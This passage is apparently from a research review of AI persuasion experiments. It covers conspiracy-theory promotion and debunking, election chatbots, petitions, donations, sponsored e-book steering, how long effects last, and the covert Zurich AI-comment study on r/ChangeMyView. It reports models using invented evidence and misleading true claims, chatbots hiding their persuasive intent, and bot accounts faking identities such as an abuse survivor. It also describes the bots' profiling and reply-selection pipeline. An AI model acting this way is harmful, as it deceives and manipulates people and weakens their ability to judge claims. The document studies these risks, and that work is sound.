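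The instruction stopped GPT-4o from promoting the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, at only 64 percent of the standard version's effect. The share of its claims that an automated fact-check rated false fell from 23 to 6 percent.

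Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on average, because accurate statements can support a false conclusion. For example, a model arguing that aircraft spray mind-control chemicals could truthfully point out that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, but leave out that cloud seeding doesn't affect people's minds. Researchers call this paltering. Checking claims one at a time won't catch it, because each claim is true.

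The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from invented evidence. When the newer models promoted conspiracy theories, about 89 percent of Gemini's claims were false, 82 percent of Grok's and 41 percent of Claude's, yet Claude raised belief in them the most and Gemini the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found in political conversations.

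GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. It argued against the theory in 63 percent and refused in 16 percent. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear the case for it. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions as the other three models, including permission to invent evidence, so a developer can apparently build this resistance into a capable model. The first version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (January 2026), covered only the GPT-4o experiments, so it could not show how much models differ.

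### What people would share

People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they were to share each one. The researchers counted a rating above 50 as willingness to share, and five language models judged which side each post took.

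After debunking conversations, the share of people who would post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no clear change. Counting only conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side, debunking had about three times as much effect on willingness to post as promotion did.

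Debunking a theory had more effect than promoting it on what people said they would share, even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear sharing something false will damage their reputation. Social networks might therefore slow the spread of a theory that a chatbot has made more believable. However, the researchers only asked people what they would do with imaginary posts, because they considered it unethical to get people to publish conspiracy theories. A person who posts anonymously, or among friends who already believe the theory, may have less to lose.

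### Consent and correction

The 2024 experiments carried relatively little risk of misinforming people. Participants gave informed consent, knew they were talking to an AI, and learned about the limitations of such models afterwards. Boissin and colleagues had to deceive some participants to test whether it mattered that the messenger was an AI.

The 2026 experiments deliberately exposed people to false claims. The consent form told participants that information in the study might not be accurate. After the model promoted a theory, participants read that the model might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and the first model's instructions. The new copy had to rebut every false claim. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exempted both the 2024 and 2026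 studies from full review.

One participant began 49 percent sure that the government uses chemtrails, supposedly chemicals sprayed from aircraft, to control people's behavior. After standard GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant was 99 percent sure. After the correction, the participant was 10 percent sure. On average, the correction in the first experiment reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where people had started. In the second experiment, average belief after the correction was 3.2 points below its starting level.

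This is good evidence that a thorough correction works immediately, but the average result does not rule out that some people still believed more than before. GPT-4o's task was also to rebut false claims, so it might have missed a misleading argument made of true ones. In exploratory analyses, promoting one theory also raised belief in others. The researchers did not measure general belief in conspiracies again after the correction, or contact participants weeks later to check whether the correction had lasted.

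### The hopeful and worried readings

In 2024, Costello and colleagues concluded that even committed believers can respond to good evidence, and hoped that models could bring it to many people. The later experiments give further grounds for hope. Accurate arguments still debunked conspiracy theories, corrections reversed the harm, and people were reluctant to share theories they had just come to find more plausible.

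The same willingness to update is also a reason to worry. People can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, so they may respond to a false account as readily as to a true one. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, both toward and away from conspiracy theories.

Which reading is right depends partly on who instructs the models. An accuracy instruction helps when the company running a chatbot wants it to be accurate, but a propagandist can omit the instruction or choose a model that complies. Propagandists are also unlikely to issue a correction afterwards, especially one written by a model with access to the entire conversation.

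The hopeful reading also requires that people get accurate answers in ordinary use. Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that searches about conspiracy theories could return accurate AI-written summaries. Google now shows AI-written summaries with many search results, but Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam report that they reinforce some conspiracy theories (*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, 2026).

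## Do these conversations change votes, spending and action, and do the effects last?

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, but campaigns, charities and companies want people to vote, give or buy. Researchers have also measured voting intentions, petition signatures, donations and product choices, and conversations with AI changed all of these in the short term. However, the prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Most of the effect on opinions had also faded when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

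### Conversations before three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then chatted for about six minutes with a model that argued for one of them, chosen at random. The researchers told the model to be respectful, rely on facts and respond to the participant's views. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

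When the models focused on policy, the one supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an account published by Cornell University). Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, similar conversations with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opponents by about 10 points. Effects also reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The effects may have been smaller for Trump and Harris because Americans had firmer opinions about them, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

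Lin and colleagues also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more support each candidate had among people whose chatbot argued for that candidate than among people whose chatbot argued for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in share planning to vote for the candidate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
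| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two opposing chatbots, so they overstate what one campaign would gain from its own chatbot. In the United States, the share planning to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with a chatbot supporting her, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with one supporting him.

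David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported changing how they intended to vote (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). Most people who moved on the 0–100 scale therefore kept their original choice. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that a chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own candidate (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

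A campaign can also gain votes by getting its supporters to turn out. American supporters of each candidate said they were about 2 points more likely to vote after talking to their own side's chatbot than after talking to the other side's. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no significant increase overall, and in Poland they found one only among Trzaskowski's supporters. Many participants had already put their chance of voting at 100 percent, which left no room for an increase. All these figures are participants' own estimates and don't measure actual turnout.

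### Facts and accuracy in the election conversations

The models' claims were mostly accurate, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The researchers checked the claims with an AI fact-checker that they had validated against professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares this difference to the finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more information about some positions than others. Inaccuracy did not obviously make the models more persuasive, since the more accurate pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters further than the pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters.

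To test whether facts matter, the researchers told some models in Canada and Poland to avoid them. Waldron reports that this made the models far less persuasive, but the results for voting intentions are less consistent. The pro-Poilievre model raised his share of the vote by 7.2 points with facts and by 2.5 points without them. Avoiding facts made no significant difference to voting intentions for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

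### The comparison with political advertising

Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift towards Harris as roughly four times larger than the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The comparison is indirect, because Lin and colleagues did not show anyone an advertisement, and the advertising figure comes from earlier experiments with other participants and candidates. The ratio is also smaller for the pro-Trump model. If the advertisements moved people by about 1 point, its 1.5-point effect was only about one and a half times as large.

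An advertisement also takes much less of a voter's time and can reach people who would never agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot. If 5 percent of all voters had such a conversation, and the campaign's share of the vote among them rose by 2.1 points, its national share would rise by about 0.1 points. That could decide a very close election, but an advertisement with a smaller effect on each viewer could gain more votes by reaching more people.

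Rand told Scientific American that the shift in the United States was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from advertisements. In the peer-review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier draft of the paper, one of the journal's referees questioned whether 2 or 3 points would matter in an election full of competing messages, and noted that the researchers had not measured any real behavior, such as turnout or donations.

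### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured real behavior in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. The researchers counted people as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

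In the first experiment, run in September 2025, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. They also led people to donate an average of 8 pence more to the organization, out of bonuses of between 50 pence and £4. In a task where each click raised money, people who had talked to a persuasive model clicked 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

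In the second experiment, in March 2026, the models raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers also let participants decide where a 25-pence donation should go, and the conversations made them 6.1 points more likely to choose the organization behind the petition.

Giving a name and an email address is a bigger commitment than moving a slider, so people are less likely to do it just to be polite. But signing a petition is still a small commitment, and participants saw the signing page right after the conversation. The models also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, although the researchers explained this afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the effects may not extend to more demanding behavior, such as getting vaccinated.

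### Inferring behavior from attitudes

The researchers then checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of models and types of conversation in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant.

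The two effects may still be related. With so few data points, the 95 percent intervals for the correlation run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes a correlation harder to detect. And the researchers correlated the average effects of different kinds of conversation, not individuals' attitudes and actions, so people's opinions may still influence whether they sign.

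Telling the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, as in earlier experiments, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 points for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 points for letting the model combine all the strategies. How much participants felt they had learned was strongly correlated with the effect on opinions (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

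An exploratory analysis suggests why. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. For example, a conversation about free buses might move an opponent's rating from 20 to 35 but still leave her with no reason to sign a petition for them. Another might leave a supporter's rating at 90 but get him to sign a petition he had been meaning to sign for weeks. A study that measured only opinions would miss the effect on the supporter, and one that measured only signatures would miss the effect on the opponent.

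Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes people's opinions, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. Most findings about what makes models persuasive, including the importance of claim density, come from experiments on opinions. Using these findings to predict votes or donations assumes that the methods that change opinions also get people to act. A safety test that measures only opinions could also miss a model that is unusually good at mobilizing sympathetic people.

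### Raising money for Save the Children

The contests between AI and human experts included one test of behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 in written conversations with participants, which lasted a median of ten minutes. Afterwards, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

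The AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus compared with a control group (95 percent interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent of the bonus (1.5 to 11.6), or about 7 pence. The paper's abstract calls the AI more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect is so wide. The 14.7-pence difference between the two effects is a more precise estimate (11.3 to 18.1).

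Some of the gap came from more people giving. The share who donated anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Donors also gave an average of 12.9 pence more with the AI.

The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what donations achieve, because this had worked well in the petition experiments. The canvassers worked for the same pay and prizes as in the contests over opinions, but again had to type rather than speak. The donors were deciding what to do with a small sum they had just received, which is easier to give away than money from their own bank account. The result shows that the AI's lead can extend to behavior, but it doesn't show how much the AI would increase larger or regular donations.

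### Choosing a book

Companies can also use chatbots to steer customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a real Kindle catalog. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others used one of five AI models, which displayed the sponsored books first and, for some participants, also tried to persuade them to choose those books.

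The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of books a person identified as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
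| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot format made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, and warnings and labels did not significantly reduce this effect. When the chatbot hid its intention to persuade, it was less persuasive but much harder to detect.

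Participants did not spend their own money. To test how much they valued their choice, the researchers let them exchange the book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. But most people preferred the dollar, so many may have cared little which book they got. That kind of choice is easier to steer than an expensive purchase.

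The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with a statistically nonsignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently resented the influence once they learned of it, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

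### How long the effects last

Whether an effect lasts matters more for votes than for donations. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor loses interest the next day, but a campaign that changes someone's mind in September needs the change to last until the election. In the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. If the effect faded by the same proportion for everyone, the 3.9-point shift towards Harris would have shrunk to about 1.3 points.

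The longest follow-up comes from the contests between AI and human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their views on the same policies 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table compares the results with those of earlier follow-ups. The British figure in the second row is from News Central TV's report.

| Conversations | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
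|---|---|---|
| US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| British policy issues, 2025 experiments | 1 month | About half |
| Conspiracy theories, 2024 experiments | 2 months | Nearly all |
| British policies, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |
| British policies, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The studies in these rows used different topics, models and participants, so the rows do not form a single curve of decay. Beliefs about conspiracy theories may last longer because people hear fewer new arguments about them than about candidates and policies. The long follow-up measured each person's views only once after the original session, so it cannot show when the effects faded, and most of the loss may have happened in the first few weeks.

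### The AI's effect and its lead over people

The AI's effect on opinions and its lead over human persuaders both shrank over the following months, but neither disappeared. Among people who answered the follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), so the AI's lead went from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

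The AI's effect and its lead over human persuaders were both still statistically significant, but small. The lead was still a reason to prefer the AI, but about 85 percent of the AI's effect had disappeared after most of a year. Its remaining effect was nearly five times the humans', up from less than twice at the start, but this ratio means little because the estimated human effect was so close to zero. The human effect may not have vanished, since its interval reaches 1.9 points.

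The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human one. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect it might, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend to be less stable. The follow-up was not preregistered, and about a third of participants did not answer it. However, people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a person, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for the missing answers.

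The Save the Children conversations raised donations on the day, but about four and a half months later neither that effect nor the AI's lead over canvassers was detectable. At that point, participants received another £1 bonus and could again donate part of it. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more.

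Repeated conversations might sustain or increase an effect, but these follow-ups did not test that. Whether they do depends on how often persuasive conversations happen outside paid studies. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, stealth persuasion in everyday chatbot use moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single overt conversation.

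## What happened in the covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, and what did it show?

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Its users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

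The AI comments probably earned deltas more often than the average human comment. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the researchers did not randomize the human comparison and dropped more than half of the posts from their analysis. Many of the AI comments also relied on invented personal experience.

### From ethics review to withdrawal

In April 2024, the university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences received a proposal for four studies on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate. Only one involved chatbots in online forums. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding.

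Accounts differ on who was responsible. The researchers wrote that the ethics committee had approved the study. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The forum's volunteer moderators wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments in their original plan to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

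The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the ethics commission had no legal power to block publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On 26 April, the moderators told the forum's users what had happened and published a list of 13 accounts that were still active.

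Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Reddit also banned the accounts (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). By 30 April, the researchers had decided not to publish, and the public link to their draft no longer worked. They apologized to the forum's users and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The draft remains available because Retraction Watch had saved a copy (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

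It is unclear how Reddit's legal demands and the university's own investigation ended. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she found media reports about the profiling of users concerning, but she had not opened a formal investigation. Her office's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (datenschutz.ch), has no heading about the case in its table of contents. The researchers have never publicly identified themselves.

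### How the system wrote its comments

The draft, an extended abstract called *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes a largely automated process:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, filtered out new posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how easy the posts were to read.
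3. In the Personalization condition, a language model read the last 100 posts and comments by the post's author and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Language models wrote 16 possible replies. In the Generic condition they saw only the post, and in the Personalization condition they also saw the guesses about its author. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The Community Aligned condition used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
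5. Another model compared the replies in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes and never less than 10.

The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. But the political scientist Kevin Munger points out in *do not worry about ethical implications* that their analysis plan allowed this review "before or shortly after" a comment appeared. Some users may therefore have read comments before any researcher had checked them. The prompt for the profiling model, from which Munger took his essay's title, included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

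### The reported results

The last column of the table divides each rate by the human baseline.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval | Multiple of the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

The comparisons among the three AI conditions are the most reliable part of the experiment, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. The Personalization condition did only 1.2 percentage points better than the Generic condition. If the groups were about equal in size, as the intervals suggest, the interval for this difference runs from about 7 points worse to 9.5 points better. This result is compatible with the very small benefit of personal data in the larger British experiments, but it doesn't rule out a substantial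 one.

The Community Aligned condition, which used a model trained on successful comments, did about half as well as the other two. Hackenburg and colleagues had also gained little by training models to imitate persuasive conversations. However, the Community Aligned condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two used three models, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

### Were the human comments a fair comparison?

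The human baseline covers root-level comments, which reply directly to the original post and, under the forum's rules, must challenge some part of it. The researchers counted a comment as a success if anyone's reply in its thread led to a delta. Limiting the baseline to root-level comments is a sensible way to exclude jokes and side discussions, but the human and AI comments still differ in several ways.

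The AI and human comments differed in the effort behind them. A person can write a root-level comment in 20 seconds, while each AI comment was chosen over 15 alternatives. Munger argues that few users would take the time to write as much as the models did, and therefore considers the ranking of AI against human users meaningless. The ranking is still relevant to how a covert bot would do against the forum's usual commenters, because one of a bot's real advantages is that it can easily write long comments and produce many alternatives. But the comparison can't show whether the AI would beat people who put comparable effort into their comments.

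Attention also affects the comparison, because the system posted one comment on each post it selected, while many human comments compete with one another. *Change My View?* (2026) analyzes a well-known collection of the forum's discussions that contains 293,297 comments on 3,051 posts, or about 96 per post. Someone who receives that many comments will read some carelessly and reward only a few. The AI comments usually arrived early, when there was less competition. The researchers say their results held when they accounted for how soon each comment appeared after the post, which reduces this problem. Human commenters also choose which posts to answer, and it is unclear from the abstract whether the human baseline excluded the posts that step 1 filtered out.

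The success rate of human comments also depends on which comments researchers count. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent in its data from the same forum. That study probably selected comments differently, so its figure can't simply replace the 2.7 percent. But compared with 10 to 15 percent, the Generic and Personalization comments would have only a modest lead, and the Community Aligned comments would have none.

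To exclude casual commenters, the researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized AI comments had a higher success rate than 99 percent of these users and 98 percent of the "experts", who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The researchers described this as close to a threshold that experts associate with existential risk from AI. This comparison is better than the one with the overall baseline, but users still chose which posts to answer and how much work to put into each comment.

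A stronger design would have randomly assigned some eligible posts to receive a comment from a paid human writer with the same time and length limits, and left others alone. Comparing against the posts left alone would have shown whether the AI comments increased the total number of people who changed their minds, because some of the deltas those comments earned might otherwise have gone to a human making the same point.

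### The missing posts

The researchers left AI-written comments on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478 of them. They discarded the other 583, or 55 percent, because the original posts were later deleted.

Researchers usually avoid excluding cases based on what happened after the treatment. A user who loses interest may delete a post without awarding a delta, so discarding that post raises the AI's success rate. The exclusions could also lower the rate, if people deleted posts because a comment had embarrassed or convinced them. Munger argues that the exclusions could explain the entire effect.

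A rough calculation suggests that the deleted posts can't by themselves explain the AI comments' advantage over the human baseline. If the three groups were equal in size, the AI comments earned about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts, or 14.6 percent. Even if none of the 583 deleted posts produced a delta, the success rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6 percent, which is still about 2.4 times the human baseline.

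The public totals give a similar figure. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That is a rate of 7.7 percent, or about 2.8 times the baseline. Neither the researchers nor The Decoder reported this rate, and unlike the published rates, it counts comments on posts that the researchers would have discarded.

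The two sets of numbers may therefore describe the same results. If people deleted 55 percent of posts throughout the experiment, about 800 of the 1,783 comments would have been on posts that survived. If nearly all of the 137 deltas were also on those posts, their success rate would be about 17 percent, not far from the 14.6 percent in the draft.

The right AI rate to compare with the human baseline depends on whether that baseline included human comments on deleted posts, and the abstract does not explain this. The AI's average rate was about 5.4 times the human rate if the baseline excluded those comments, but a ratio between 2 and 3 is fairer if it included them. The choice also affects how the AI ranks against individual users. A rate of 7.7 percent would rank below the 9.0 percent of the Community Aligned comments, which placed around the 88th percentile of users and the 75th percentile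 of experts.

### Accounts and comments that don't add up

The published counts differ partly because they cover different periods and different sets of comments.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 34 accounts | All the accounts the researchers tried to use |
| 13 accounts | Those still active when the moderators went public |
| 33 accounts | Authors of the comments in the released archive |
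| 1,061 posts | Posts in the researchers' draft, before exclusions |
| 1,532 comments on 1,515 posts | The released archive |
| 1,783 comments | The total that The Decoder reported |

The researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running, which probably explains why it covers fewer posts than the archive. No source explains the difference of 251 comments between the archive and The Decoder's total. Some comments may have disappeared before anyone compiled the archive. The archive also covers five Reddit forums, so a few of its comments may come from outside r/ChangeMyView.

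The difference between 34 and 13 accounts is the 21 that were "shadow-banned" within the first two weeks, according to comments by the researchers quoted in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Other users can't see what a shadow-banned account posts, so its comments can't earn deltas, and including them would make the AI look less persuasive than it was. The effect is probably small. If 200 of the 1,783 comments were invisible, the success rate among the rest would be 8.7 percent instead of 7.7.

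The total of 137 deltas is plausible. It would average 10.5 for each of the 13 surviving accounts, which is within the publicly reported range of 6 to 12 for individual accounts.

The bans also qualify the researchers' suggestion that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. In support of it, they wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. The users' silence is also weak evidence, because some may have had suspicions that they kept to themselves. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure people that discussing the fake accounts would not break one of the forum's rules.

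### What a delta records

A delta is a public message to a comment's author, and users award it for very different amounts of change in their views. *Change My View?* distinguishes full reversals from modifications, in which people qualify their opinion, and from concessions, in which they admit a point is good without fully changing their mind.

An example in the researchers' draft shows how small the change of view behind a delta can be. A user argued that teachers of subjects with staff shortages should earn more. One commenter replied that unequal pay would breed resentment between departments, and the user awarded a delta with thanks for pointing out neglected factors. Another commenter proposed raising pay for all teachers and got a delta for a "good argument". The user did not say in either reply that they had abandoned the original idea.

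People come to the forum willing to hear objections, and awarding a delta is also a polite way to thank someone for a careful reply. A long, courteous and well-organized comment might earn more deltas than a short one even if it changed no more opinions. Users who do change their minds may also forget to award a delta or prefer not to admit the change in public.

The standard experiment avoids some of these problems by asking people to rate their opinion privately before and after a conversation. The Zurich researchers had no such ratings, so nobody can convert an 18 percent delta rate into points on a 0–100 scale or compare it directly with the effects measured in the paid studies. They also did not contact users later to check whether any change had lasted.

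Some of the posts may not have come from people. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, criticize the researchers for not controlling for bots and trolls, and suggest that models may have been persuading other models. They don't estimate how often this may have happened. The profiling model read each author's history and might have exposed some obvious bots, but it was used only in the Personalization condition and was not meant to detect them.

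### Invented experience

The moderators gave several examples of AI accounts with false identities, including a survivor of statutory rape, a counselor for victims of abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another account mentioned working at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. These examples could have been rare among the more than a thousand comments.

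In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They found that in 42.9 percent of the comments, the account adopted an identity by claiming in the first person to belong to a social group, work in a profession or have lived through something such as a trauma. In 64.7 percent, the account used personal experience to support its argument. The second figure can be higher because someone can, for instance, describe meeting well-informed construction workers without claiming to be one.

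Many comments combined these claims with other kinds of evidence. About three-quarters cited an outside authority, such as a law or a study, while only 3.9 percent claimed formal credentials. Nearly all (93.3 percent) challenged or corrected the user, but 72.6 percent also conceded something or partly agreed.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a Llama model to classify the comments. They checked 100 of its identity classifications and found no systematic errors. For claims of experience, they relied on an earlier validation of the same categories on other comments from the forum, so the 64.7 percent figure for experience is less certain than the 42.9 percent figure for identity. They report that human commenters claim authority much less often, but that comparison comes from separate studies, and they have not yet compared the AI comments with human replies to the same posts.

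Some of the Generic and Community Aligned comments must have used invented identities, although The Decoder suggested that these were part of the Personalization condition. Jaidka and Ahmed found invented identities in 42.9 percent of all comments. If the software assigned about a third of the posts to each condition, personalized comments could account for only 33 percent, even if every one of them used an invented identity. The archive doesn't identify each comment's condition, so nobody outside the research team can calculate how many of the other comments used one.

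The delta rates therefore reflect the combined effect of the model's arguments, the selection of replies, apparent human authorship and, in many cases, false testimony. They don't show whether a model's reasoning alone is more convincing than a person's. Users of the forum assume that they are talking to people, so a story about working in a shelter counts as evidence. Human commenters could invent the same story, but the experiment did not measure how many did.

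The content analysis also doesn't show that the invented stories earned the deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare successful comments with unsuccessful ones, and even that comparison could mislead. Posts about sexual violence may attract more personal stories than posts about tax policy, and the people who write them may be more or less willing to award deltas for other reasons. In the chat experiments, models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and most of the comments on r/ChangeMyView cited outside sources too. To tell whether the stories or the factual claims persuaded people, researchers would need an experiment that bars the AI from claiming personal experience in a randomly chosen subset of its messages.

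## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary chatbot use?

So far, persuasion in experiments seems to carry over only weakly to ordinary chatbot use. In a 2026 field experiment, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against people's views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It moved opinion about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. Most everyday conversations gave the chatbot no chance to bring up UBI, and its brief remarks had little effect when it did. There is also little sign that AI persuasion has swung real elections, but much of that evidence could not reveal a small effect or a campaign that nobody noticed.

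### Eight weeks of quiet arguments

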